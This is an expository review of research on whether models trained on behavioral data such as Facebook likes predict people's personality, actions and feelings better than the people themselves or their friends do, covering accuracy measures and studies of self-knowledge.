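# Whether models built on behavioral data predict individuals better than the individuals predict themselves

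## What is being compared, and how accuracy is measured

Statistical models can estimate how outgoing a person is, whether they will cancel a subscription next month, or which film they will enjoy. The estimates come from records of the person's behavior, such as the pages they like, their purchases, their phone's location and their chatbot messages. A popular claim is that these estimates are already better than the ones people make about themselves, or soon will be. Researchers in personality psychology, marketing, medicine, political science and, lately, language models have studied this claim, but they do not all mean the same thing by "better".

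In a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data "can understand me better than I understand myself" (*Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, 2020). Six years earlier, the Observer newspaper attributed a similar belief to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, then working at Google. In HuffPost's account of the article, Google would soon "know you better than your intimate partner does. Better, perhaps, than even yourself". The words are the newspaper's summary, though later writers have quoted them as Kurzweil's own.

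Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves*, collected headlines claiming that Google, Facebook, recommender systems and "big data" know people better than they know themselves. People now make the same claim about chatbots that remember their users. Blashki (2026), in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, describes asking an AI assistant at a medical clinic about a child's rash. The assistant gave a sensible answer, then asked whether the child was a patient or a grandchild. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", but he does not promise that it will understand you better than you do.

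### Three claims

In his speech, Harari says a system with enough data would reveal personality type, political views, sexual preferences, mental weaknesses, and deepest fears and hopes. He adds that it "can predict our feelings and decisions". These are at least three claims, which researchers can test separately.

The trait claim is that a model can describe what someone is like more accurately than that person can. Psychologists mostly test it on the Big Five, the standard personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, but it also covers political views and sexual orientation. The action claim is about what someone will do, such as buy a product, vote or quit a job. The feelings claim is about what someone will feel or like later, such as whether they will enjoy a film they haven't seen.

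Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. A supermarket may use last year's receipts to forecast a shopper's basket next week almost perfectly, yet be unable to tell whether the shopper is shy. Someone who describes their own shyness very well may still be very bad at forecasting how often they will go to the gym.

Harari also says the system could manipulate feelings and decisions, which is a separate matter. Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, describes two separate steps in Columbia Magazine's *What Your Digital Footprint Says About You*. An algorithm infers who someone is from their data, and then somebody uses the result to try to influence them. A model could be very good at the first step and still give nobody much influence over what the person does next.

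Razinsky objects to the whole comparison, arguing that self-understanding is the ongoing work of making sense of one's own experience, which differs in kind from a stock of facts that an outsider could hold more of. Razinsky also thinks that people do this work badly, with gaps and biases, and grants that algorithmic knowledge can outperform a person's own. The objection seems right about understanding, since a correct forecast that someone will leave their marriage doesn't explain why they will leave or what leaving means to them. But the claims about traits, actions and feelings concern who makes the more accurate statement, which Razinsky's argument does not address.

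### Four sources of prediction

"Better" also needs an opponent. In most of the research, a prediction about a person comes from one of four places.

A person can give a self-report, which is a statement about their own traits, habits, feelings or past behavior, or a self-prediction, which is a forecast of their own future behavior or feelings. A stated intention ("I will vote on Tuesday") counts as a self-prediction. The distinction matters because someone can describe their past accurately and still predict their future poorly.

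An informant report comes from people who know the person. On Hidden Brain's *What Your Online Self Reveals About You*, Matz recalls growing up in a German village of 500 people and being torn over whether to take a year off to travel after finishing school. The neighbors urged it, saying Matz had always craved to leave. Matz now thinks they held "a slightly less biased and maybe self-critical version of myself". Informants have little or no stake in the person's self-image, but they see only the part of the person's life that happens in front of them.

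Another point of comparison is the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a group or in one person's own past. Suppose someone has gone to the gym about once a week since January and plans three visits next week. The base-rate forecast is one visit. This forecast requires no machine learning and will often be more accurate than the plan. If a model also beats the plan but only matches the base rate, its advantage over the plan comes from the regularity of the habit.

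The fourth source is a model trained on digital traces, the records people leave when they use a device or service. Matz sorts these into "identity claims", which people put out on purpose (a post, a playlist, a followed page), and "behavioral residue", which they leave without thinking about it (card payments, searches, the phone's location). Researchers are interested in the residue because people don't produce it for an audience.

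The person and the model have different information. The person may know about a job offer that arrived this morning and isn't in any record yet, while the model may use ten years of receipts that the person has forgotten. When one predicts more accurately than the other, the difference may come from better information, better judgment, or both.

### Why pooled records help

Models of this kind learn from aggregate data, and "aggregate" has two senses that are easy to run together.

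One sense is many acts of one person. Any single act is a poor guide to character, because it has its own local causes: a headache, a birthday, rain. Across many acts those causes push in different directions and mostly cancel, while the underlying tendency is there every time. A standard result in psychological measurement, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the size of the effect. If two single acts of the same kind correlate at ρ across people, then the averages of two separate sets of k acts correlate at

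kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0.1, knowing whether someone chatted to a stranger on Monday barely helps to guess whether they did on Thursday. But two 10-day averages correlate at 0.53, and two 100-day averages at 0.92. The formula assumes that each act reflects the same tendency and that the local causes are unrelated. Averaging does not remove a cause that the acts share. For example, if someone likes pages to look cultured, a thousand likes will have the same slant as ten.

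Models also draw on data from many people. One person's likes can't be interpreted on their own, so researchers fit a model to data from thousands of other people who liked the same pages and whose traits are recorded. Matz describes a study that estimated income from Facebook posts and found that people with lower incomes wrote more about themselves and about the present. Hardly anyone could discover this pattern by introspection, because finding it requires comparing many people.

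Training a model on many people's ratings also averages out individual raters' quirks, so the model ends up closer to their shared view than a single rater is. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, researchers trained models on human ratings of applicants' essays. On essays that several people had read, the model's scores correlated with research assistants' ratings at 0.74, while the assistants' ratings correlated with each other at 0.69. For admissions officers, the correlations were 0.60 between model and officer and 0.28 between officers. These figures measure agreement with raters, not whether the applicants had the qualities.

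### Fitting a model and testing it

Researchers usually recruit volunteers, say 10,000, who share their traces and fill in a personality questionnaire. They set aside 1,000 of these people and fit the model on the other 9,000, choosing a weight for every page, word or purchase so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. They then use the model to predict the scores of the 1,000 from their traces alone, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. Often they repeat this with a different group held out each time, a method called cross-validation.

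Models must be tested on people whose data was not used to fit them, because a model with tens of thousands of weights can fit almost any set of answers, including their random variation. Its score on the people it was fitted to is therefore little evidence of how well it predicts others. For the action claim, the traces must also predate the outcome. A model that "predicts" a cancellation from records that include a visit to the cancellation page is detecting a cancellation already under way.

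Held-out volunteers come from the same pool as the rest, so a good score on them does not guarantee a good score in another country, or five years later when people like different pages.

### Measures of accuracy

The most common measure is the correlation, r, which shows how closely two quantities rise and fall together across people. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other explains. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 85,000 people in which counts of word categories explained about 5% of the variation, or a correlation of about 0.22.

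Correlation does not measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. If everyone overstates next month's gym visits by six, forecasts and visits correlate perfectly even though every forecast is wrong. This matters for self-prediction because people may rank themselves correctly against others while all erring in the same flattering direction.

For outcomes that either happen or do not, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is more informative than the percentage of correct predictions, which depends heavily on the base rate. The same MoveTheNeedle.news article covers millionways, a startup that in November 2026 launched a model said to predict how people think,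 decide and act, with a claimed accuracy of 90%. If 90% of a firm's staff stay through any given year, predicting that everyone will stay is also 90% accurate, but has an AUC of 0.5.

A high AUC can be misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people will have a medical crisis, and a model flags 1,000 people, including 80 of those 100. Its AUC is about 0.85, but 920 of the 1,000 people it flagged will not have a crisis.

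What does a correlation mean for one person? Suppose two measures both follow the normal bell curve, such as a model's extraversion score and a questionnaire's, and ask how often the model puts someone on the correct side of the median. The answer is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This is because one can build any such pair of measures from two independent random numbers, which together give a point in a random direction from the origin of a plane. For each measure, a line through the origin separates the points above its median from those below. The two lines cross at an angle whose cosine is r, and one measure is above its median while the other is below only when the point lands in one of the two wedges with that angle. When r = 1 the lines coincide and the wedges vanish, and when r = 0 the lines are perpendicular and the wedges cover half the plane.

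Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, reported r = 0.49 for judgments by Facebook friends and r = 0.56 for a model that used Facebook likes. The formula converts these correlations to 66% and 69%.

| Correlation (r) | Variation explained (r²) | Placed on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
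| 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| 0.49 | 24% | 66% |
| 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

Out of 100 people, the friends sort about 66 correctly and the model about 69, while a coin flip would sort 50 correctly. The model's lead of three people is real. Both do better on people they place far from the middle. When the model puts someone one and a half standard deviations above average, the chance that the person is above the median is about 85%. For someone it puts just above average, the chance is barely above 50%.

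Part of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire's unreliability. People who answer the same questions a few weeks apart do not give identical answers, and the correlation between the two sets is the test-retest consistency. If it is 0.80, even a perfect measure of the stable trait would correlate with one sitting's answers at only √0.80, or about 0.89. Psychologists therefore sometimes correct a correlation for unreliable measures by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* tested whether good judges of personality are also good at recognizing emotions, and this correction raised its small to medium correlations to around 0.50. In the admissions study's uncorrected results, the model matched human ratings better on qualities that humans rated more consistently, and this relationship was nearly perfect across qualities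 (r = 0.95 for the research assistants).

Corrections can also change which predictor looks more accurate, so it matters which ones were made. If the questionnaire's reliability is again 0.80, correcting for that alone raises the friends' accuracy from 0.49 to 0.55 and the model's from 0.56 to 0.63, so the model stays ahead. If the friends' ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and we correct for that too, the friends rise to 0.65 and pass the model. That 0.65 describes idealized friends whose ratings contain no random error. It may interest a theorist, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to ask a real friend or run the model.

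### The problem of the criterion

All these measures compare a prediction with a criterion, the thing that counts as the right answer. Nobody can look up a person's true extraversion, so for traits researchers usually use the person's own questionnaire answers. Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* explains that the Facebook study tested how closely the computer could match the subject's own scores. By that measure the person is right by definition. A model can beat a friend at guessing what the person would say about themselves, but it cannot be shown to beat the person. At most, it could match the person's first answers more closely than their own second attempt does, much as the admissions model agreed with raters more than they agreed with one another. It would then be a more consistent record of how the person sees themselves,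 but that view could still be mistaken.

The solution is to measure accuracy against a criterion that does not come from the person. Park, Schwartz and colleagues, who estimated personality from the language of social media posts, checked their estimates against informant reports and external criteria as well as self-reports, and measured their stability over six months. Informant reports are not fully independent, because friends learn much of what they believe about someone from that person's own account. An outcome such as drinking or ill health is external only if it does not come from another questionnaire.

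The claim about actions mostly avoids this difficulty, because researchers can check what people said they would do against till receipts or electoral rolls. Claims about feelings avoid it only in part. Someone might forecast on Friday how much they will enjoy Sunday's party, then rate their enjoyment on Sunday night. A model could easily come closer to the Sunday rating than the Friday forecast did, and that would be a fair win over self-prediction. But to show that the model was more accurate than the Sunday rating itself, a researcher would need a measure of enjoyment more trustworthy than the person's own report.

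## How accurately people describe and predict themselves

The better people know themselves, the harder it is for a model to predict them more accurately than they can. Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013), in *This Examined Life*, define self-knowledge as the accuracy of people's beliefs about themselves, including both passing moods and lasting habits. People may know their inner states (whether they feel anxious), their habits (how much television they watch) and their future acts (whether they will finish an essay by Friday). Habits are the easiest to check, because someone else can count them.

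Most people think they judge their own behavior more accurately than they judge other people's. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) asked 61 people in Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviors, such as arguing and commuting. The volunteers rated how accurately people judge how much they do each one themselves, and how accurately they judge how much their friends and family do it. They rated self-judgment as more accurate for 24 of the 25 behaviors, usually by a wide margin. They thought people judge laughing about equally well in themselves and in others.

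### Everyday habits

To check whether the volunteers were right, Vazire and Mehl needed a record of behavior independent of them and their friends. They recruited 80 undergraduates, and 79 finished the study. Each student rated from 1 to 7 how much they did each behavior compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew the student well, typically a close friend, parent or partner, filled in the same ratings online.

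The students then wore a small audio recorder for four days. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the wearer could not tell when. This produced about 300 usable clips per student, or two and a half hours of sound. Research assistants listened to the clips and noted whether the student was talking, watching television, sitting in a lecture and so on. The researchers used the share of clips containing a behavior as the measure of how often the student actually did it. They merged two overlapping behaviors and dropped four that the recorder captured poorly, which left 20.

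Across the 20 behaviors, the students' own ratings correlated with the recordings at an average of r = 0.26, and so did the combined ratings of their friends and family. At that correlation, ratings place about 58 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. A single friend's ratings were almost as accurate, with an average correlation of 0.23.

These figures probably understate how well people know themselves. Four days is a short sample of anyone's life, so even a perfect judge of someone's habits would not match it exactly. The rating scale also required students to compare themselves with others. To rate their laughter, for example, they had to know how much other people laugh. Their average rating for laughing was 5.4, although 4 meant "average". A model trained on thousands of people already accounts for how they compare with one another.

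The averages hide large differences between behaviors. The table gives some of the correlations with the recordings.

| Behavior | Student's own rating | Friends' and family's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Spending time with others | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Being outdoors | 0.11 | 0.05 |
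| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |

We should not read too much into individual rows. With fewer than 80 students, only the gaps for arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and we would expect one of the 20 comparisons to reach it by chance. There is stronger evidence that the two sets of ratings contained different information. Adding the informants' ratings to the student's own improved the prediction for 7 of the 20 behaviors, and adding the student's ratings to the informants' also improved it for 7. Together, the ratings correlated with behavior at an average of 0.33, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the weights using the same students they tested them on.

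The study favored the students in two ways. They rated themselves just before the recording began, so they could have acted in line with their ratings. Many of the informants were also parents or hometown friends, who had not seen how the students lived at college. The students still only tied with the informants in accuracy, which counts against the common belief that we know our own habits better than anyone else does.

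### What other people see better

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts which traits people judge more accurately in themselves and which traits others judge more accurately. It sorts traits by how easily others can observe them and by how "evaluative" they are, meaning how good or bad it is to have them. The model predicts that self-ratings will be more accurate for traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, because other people have little evidence. It predicts that others will be more accurate for highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves neutrally.

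Vazire tested this by having 165 people rate their own traits, having four friends rate each of them, and comparing the ratings with how the participants behaved and performed in laboratory tasks. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, Vazire describes the task for anxiety. Participants were told that experts would evaluate their speech, then had to tell a stern experimenter what they liked and disliked about their own bodies. Coders then watched the videos for nervous hand and mouth movements.

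Self-ratings predicted anxiety and self-esteem better than friends' ratings did. The anxiety result is strong evidence for self-ratings because the coders were outsiders looking for visible signs, which should if anything have favored the friends. Friends' ratings were better predictors of intelligence and creativity. There was no difference on assertiveness and talkativeness, although Vazire had expected friends to be the better judges of overt behavior. Others seem to judge our behavior better than we do when it is something people care about being good at, but not in general.

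The friends judged participants' intelligence more accurately than the participants did, but not because the participants were vain. The friends' ratings were often more flattering than the participants' own. According to Vazire in *Knowing Others and Being Known*, the friends misjudged how intelligent participants were but still gave the highest ratings to the most intelligent people. Self-ratings had almost no relationship to the test results, since some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 33,033 people, also found little sign of general vanity, as the average self-rating on the Big Five traits was nearly identical to the average rating from informants. The averages could still match if ratings of individuals had large errors in both directions.

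In a later study, *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, Sun and Vazire looked at how people were behaving at a given moment instead of in general. For a week, 248 people wore the recorder and reported four times a day on how they were acting. Observers rated the same moments from the audio. According to Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks*, participants were good at judging how conscientious they were being and worse at noticing when they were being rude. This fits Vazire's model reasonably well, as few people want to think of themselves as rude.

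Self-ratings have done worse in laboratory studies than in the four-day recordings. In a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues, which Vazire and Mehl summarize, people's ratings of their own personalities correlated with their coded laboratory behavior at an average of 0.28, and their acquaintances' ratings at 0.44. The acquaintances did better in nearly every comparison, including on talkativeness, starting jokes and feeling cheated by life, according to a personality textbook, W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*. In a 1993 study by Levesque and Kenny, even strangers who had met the participants briefly were better than the participants at predicting how outgoing the participants would be (0.65 against 0.39).

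These results call for caution for two reasons. People may behave unusually in a laboratory because they know someone is watching. The coders whose judgments serve as the criterion also see people from the outside, as acquaintances and strangers do, so they may make the same errors. If a shy person has learned to chat easily, for example, coders and acquaintances will agree that the person is outgoing. Vazire and Mehl accept that a version of this objection applies to their own recordings, but reply that a friend's impression comes from years of contact and has little in common with counting sounds in a clip.

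### Friends' ratings and length of life

Death records can be used to test personality ratings without favoring an outsider's point of view. *Your Friends Know How Long You Will Live* (Jackson, Connolly and colleagues, 2015) used a study that began between 1935 and 1938 with 600 people in their mid-20s, most of them engaged to be married. The participants rated their own personalities, and close friends, including their bridesmaids and groomsmen, rated them too. The researchers followed the records through 2013, by which time nearly all the participants had died.

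Friends' personality ratings predicted longevity better than self-ratings did. Men lived longer if their friends had rated them as more conscientious and open, and women lived longer if their friends had rated them as more emotionally stable and agreeable. Fox News reported that the risk of death was 30% lower than average for the men whose friends rated them most conscientious, and 15% lower for the women rated most stable and agreeable. Washington University in St. Louis' *Friends know how long you'll live, study finds* reports that men's self-ratings were of some use in predicting longevity and women's were of very little.

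Jackson gives two possible reasons. Friends may see something the person misses, and researchers can average several friends' ratings but have only one self-report. Averaging could explain much of the result. In Vazire and Mehl's study, the ratings of two informants who knew the same student correlated at only 0.32 on average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such informants would correlate at 0.70 with the average of another five. So the longevity result shows that a panel of friends can know a participant better than the participant does, but not that any single friend did.

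The paper's title also overstates the finding, because the friends rated personality and did not guess how long anyone would live. Oddly, the protective traits were entirely different for men and women. Jackson thinks this may reflect the 1930s, when an easygoing temperament suited the role society expected of wives, and expects smaller differences in a modern sample.

Vazire and Mehl also cite medical studies that found the same pattern with only one informant per patient, so averaging several people's ratings cannot explain the informants' advantage. Rohrbaugh and colleagues (2004) asked heart failure patients and their spouses how well the patients could manage their illness. The spouses' ratings helped predict four-year survival even after the researchers accounted for the patients' own ratings. Smith and colleagues (2007) found that patients whose spouses rated them as more hostile had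 more severe calcium deposits in their coronary arteries, while patients' ratings of their own hostility showed no such association.

### Predicting one's own good deeds

*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews the psychologist David Dunning's decades of research on how well people judge themselves and predict their own behavior. In experiments by Epley and Dunning, students predicted whether they would do something generous or public-spirited. The researchers also collected predictions about other students, then checked what people did. Balcetis and Dunning ran a similar experiment in which an assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of either one student or a group of three.

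| Act | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for other people | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game that rewards betrayal | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Help with the spilled jigsaw, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help with the spilled jigsaw, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

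The predictions for other people were also too optimistic in every row, but by much less. The jigsaw experiment suggests why. Students expected the presence of bystanders to lower other people's rate of helping by 22 percentage points, and the actual drop was 27. But they expected no drop in their own rate. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism", meaning that people understand fairly well how circumstances shape behavior but think they are exempt.

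Dunning reports that self-predictions were also barely better than other people's predictions at ranking individuals against one another. Such rankings can be correct even if everyone overestimates themselves. In one of the voting studies, people's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, compared with 0.48 for predictions by strangers who had read five facts about each person's view of the election. People presumably knew hundreds of other relevant things about themselves, but this knowledge seems to have added very little.

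People mispredict themselves partly because they give their aspirations too much weight. Dunning describes work in which he and Helzer asked students to predict exam scores. Students relied on the score they were aiming for when predicting their own result, but on past results when predicting someone else's, and past results were the better guide. Koehler and colleagues (2011) found a similar contrast when they offered people a service to help them keep to a monthly budget. People expected it to make almost no difference to them, because they thought what mattered was how strongly they intended to save, but they estimated that it would make other people 17 percentage points more likely to meet their goals. The actual increase was about 11 points.

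It is unclear how widely these results apply, because most of the participants were students in North America and Dunning reports that the error is smaller in less individualist cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, children predicted how many candies they would give away if asked, and were asked to give some away a week later. Children from individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave, on average, the number they had predicted.

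### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge how long their own work will take. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People believe that a project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honors theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. When the researchers asked them to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the average prediction was 49 days, and more than half missed that date too. These averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real delays were longer.

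Yet the predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who named later dates tended to finish later. Adding three weeks to each student's date would have made the predictions right on average, without any other information about the student. A model can easily outdo self-predictions this way, but it would be misleading to call that knowing people better than they know themselves. A more impressive model would also predict the order in which students finished more accurately than their own dates did.

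Another of the experiments examined why people don't add the three weeks themselves. Students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, and Buehler and colleagues sorted the remarks into seven kinds, similar to those in Osberg and Shrauger's 1986 research on self-prediction. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for getting the work done, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about problems that might come up. The students remembered being late before, but they tended to blame a temporary cause specific to that project, more so than when explaining a friend's lateness. Someone who blames last month's delay on a broken printer would see no reason to expect another delay this month.

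The researchers then tried to get people to use their own base rates, meaning how close to the deadline they usually finished. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer logged when each student completed it. One group simply made a prediction. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, but still predicted finishing a day too early on average. A third group also had to work out the date they would finish if this assignment went like the earlier ones, and describe how that might happen. This group no longer predicted too early on average, and 60% of them finished by the date they had predicted, compared with 29% of the group that only made a prediction.

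Attending to the past did not make the predictions more accurate on average, though. Students in the final group missed by 1.9 days, and those who had no prompting missed by 1.8. But as many students in the final group finished earlier than they predicted as finished later. One reason their predictions were no more accurate is that their memories were a bad guide to this task. They recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial well before that, and Buehler and colleagues could not say why. Either the memories were wrong or the task was unusual. If the memories were wrong, a model with access to the true finishing dates would have a real advantage over the person.

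Other people don't necessarily do better. Buehler and colleagues showed new volunteers the details of these students and asked them to predict the finishing dates. The volunteers thought much more than the students had about the students' past records and what might go wrong, but their predictions were no closer to the truth. They were too pessimistic by 1.7 days, while the students had been too optimistic by 1.3.

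### What people know that others don't

Vazire and Carlson, whose work documents the blind spots, still describe people's views of their own personalities as "largely accurate". Even in the four-day recordings, the students' self-ratings were statistically significantly linked to their behavior for 13 of the 20 habits, when about one would be expected by chance. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, Zola, Condon and Revelle compared 921 people's descriptions of themselves with ratings from their acquaintances and found that the two corresponded strongly.

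People also have information that no record contains, such as a decision made that morning to resign. Unlike a friend who predicts the resignation, they can also make the prediction come true by handing in the letter.

In a 1996 study by Shrauger and colleagues, people predicted events in their own lives over the next six months, such as playing cards, forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that fell flat, and did so more accurately than those close to them. But as Vazire and Mehl point out, Shrauger and colleagues checked the predictions against people's own reports six months later. This favors self-predictions, because someone who thinks of themselves as forgetful may both predict and remember more forgotten appointments.

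Private information gives people a smaller advantage in predicting themselves than it seems to, because they misuse it. For example, much of the evidence on voting, giving and budgeting shows people treating their intentions as if nothing could prevent them from following through. In a 1999 study by MacDonald and Ross, which Dunning cites, college students' roommates and parents predicted how long the students' relationships would last more accurately than the students did, even though the students knew how they felt and had a say in whether to stay together.

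## Judging personality from likes and other digital traces

In the four-day recordings, students described their own habits about as accurately as their friends and family did. A model that judges people more accurately than their friends do may therefore also judge them more accurately than they judge themselves. The best-known evidence for such a model comes from Facebook. An app called myPersonality let Facebook users take psychological tests and donate their profiles to research. This gave psychologists both questionnaire scores and lists of likes for tens of thousands of people, the data they needed to train a model.

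### From a list of likes to a trait score

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, started from a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 things they could like, such as bands, brands, films and slogans. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 if not. The average volunteer had 170 likes, so about 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells held a 1.

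A regression cannot make good use of this table as it stands. With almost as many columns as rows, it would fit the random variation in the volunteers' scores. Kosinski and colleagues therefore compressed the table with singular value decomposition, which approximates it as the product of three much smaller ones:

L ≈ U S Vᵀ

L is the original table. U gives each person a position on 100 dimensions, V gives each liked item a position on the same dimensions, and S holds the size of each dimension. The table rebuilt from these three matrices has the smallest total squared error of any reconstruction that uses 100 dimensions. Each dimension reflects likes that tend to occur together, not a meaning chosen in advance. One might, for example, separate people who like jazz and satirical news from people who like neither.

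Compression also helps with people who have few likes. Suppose someone has liked John Coltrane and little else. If other Coltrane fans often like *The Daily Show*, compression will place this person near them, and the prediction will draw on their traits.

The last step is a regression on the 100 positions. For age, the equation is

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's positions and the βs are the weights that the researchers fit. For yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone smokes, they used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. They tested the models by cross-validation, in ten rounds.

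Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, who compared a model with Facebook friends in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used a kind of regression called LASSO that discards predictors of little use. It chooses the weights that minimize

½ Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ Σ |β|

The first term is the prediction error, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight. Suppose the liked pages are uncorrelated and on a common scale. If ordinary regression would give a page a weight of 0.05 and λ is 0.02, LASSO gives it 0.03. If ordinary regression would give it 0.01, LASSO gives it zero, which drops the page from the model. With tens of thousands of pages, many will correlate faintly with a trait by chance, and the penalty removes most of them. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best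 for people whose data they didn't use to fit the model.

### What likes reveal

Kosinski and colleagues' model predicted some attributes very well. Its AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for men from women, 0.88 for gay from straight men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.75 for gay from straight women. It was 0.60 for whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21, which is low but better than guessing.

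The paper's abstract reports that the model correctly distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen gay man above a randomly chosen straight man, not the share of men it would classify correctly. Identifying the gay men in the sample is much harder than ranking a pair, because they made up only 4.3% of the men. If scores followed a bell curve in both groups, a cutoff that caught half of the gay men would also catch about 5% of the straight men, so it would flag about two straight men for every gay man.

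Many of the useful likes had no obvious connection with the attribute they helped predict. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users whose profiles marked them as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more common signals, such as liking Britney Spears. Kosinski and colleagues warned that staying away from obviously revealing pages may therefore not keep the information private.

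Personality was harder to predict. Predictions from likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for each of the other three traits, compared with 0.75 for age. The questionnaire's test-retest consistency for openness was only 0.50, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that a person's likes are roughly as informative about openness as their test score. That seems fair, but the match partly reflects how noisy the test was. A perfect measure of openness would have correlated with one sitting of that test at about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. For the other traits, the model's correlations were only about half the questionnaire's test-retest consistency.

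In a group of 500 users with at least 300 likes each, predictions from a single randomly chosen like were slightly better than guessing. Each additional like improved the predictions, but by less than the one before.

### The model against friends and family

For the 2015 study, 86,220 myPersonality users completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers had likes for 70,520 of them. Users could also invite Facebook friends and relatives to judge their personality on a 10-item form. Of the users, 17,622 had one judge and 14,410 had two.

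Averaged over the five traits, the model's correlation with the users' own scores (0.56) was higher than the friends' (0.49) but slightly lower than the spouses' (0.58). According to a University of Cambridge statement titled *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse.

Users in the study had 227 likes on average, enough for the model to judge them more accurately than anyone but a spouse. But a few very active users raise an average like this. In Kosinski and colleagues' 2013 sample, which came from the same app, the average was 170 but the median was 68. For a user with 68 likes, the model would roughly tie with a friend or housemate, and parents, siblings and spouses would still be more accurate.

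The study scored both the model and the friends by how well they matched the user's own questionnaire answers. The researchers had trained the model on other users' questionnaires, so it learned how people with certain likes describe themselves. Suppose people who like meditation pages tend to call themselves calm, whether or not they are. The model would predict "calm" for them and usually score well. A friend who has seen one of them lose their temper every week would answer "not calm", and the study would count this as a mistake.

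This problem is worst for traits that friends judge more accurately than people judge themselves. In Vazire's laboratory study, friends judged participants' intelligence better than the participants did. Openness is the Big Five trait closest to intelligence, and in both Facebook studies it was the trait on which likes matched the questionnaire best. If people describe their own openness poorly, that match is weak evidence that the models judge it well.

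The friends' form also had only two questions per trait, while the users' had twenty, and shorter forms have more random error. This makes a gap of 0.07 less impressive, though it may not have mattered much, since according to the Cambridge statement the friends' accuracy was similar to the average in decades of earlier research on how well people judge those they know.

The University of Cambridge opens its statement by claiming that computers can judge a person's personality better than their friends, relatives and even their partner. The study supports only the narrower claim that, with enough likes, a model can predict someone's answers to a personality questionnaire better than most people who know them can.

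Youyou and colleagues also reported that computer models agreed with one another more than human judges did. This is evidence of consistency but only weak evidence of accuracy, since models that make the same errors also agree.

### The comparison with self-ratings

To compare the model with the users themselves, the researchers needed a criterion other than the questionnaire. They took 13 outcomes, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health, and tested how well the model's five trait scores, a friend's ratings and the user's own questionnaire scores each predicted them. The model's scores predicted 12 of the 13 outcomes better than the friends' ratings did, and four better than the self-ratings did: activity on Facebook, substance use, field of study and the size of the user's social network.

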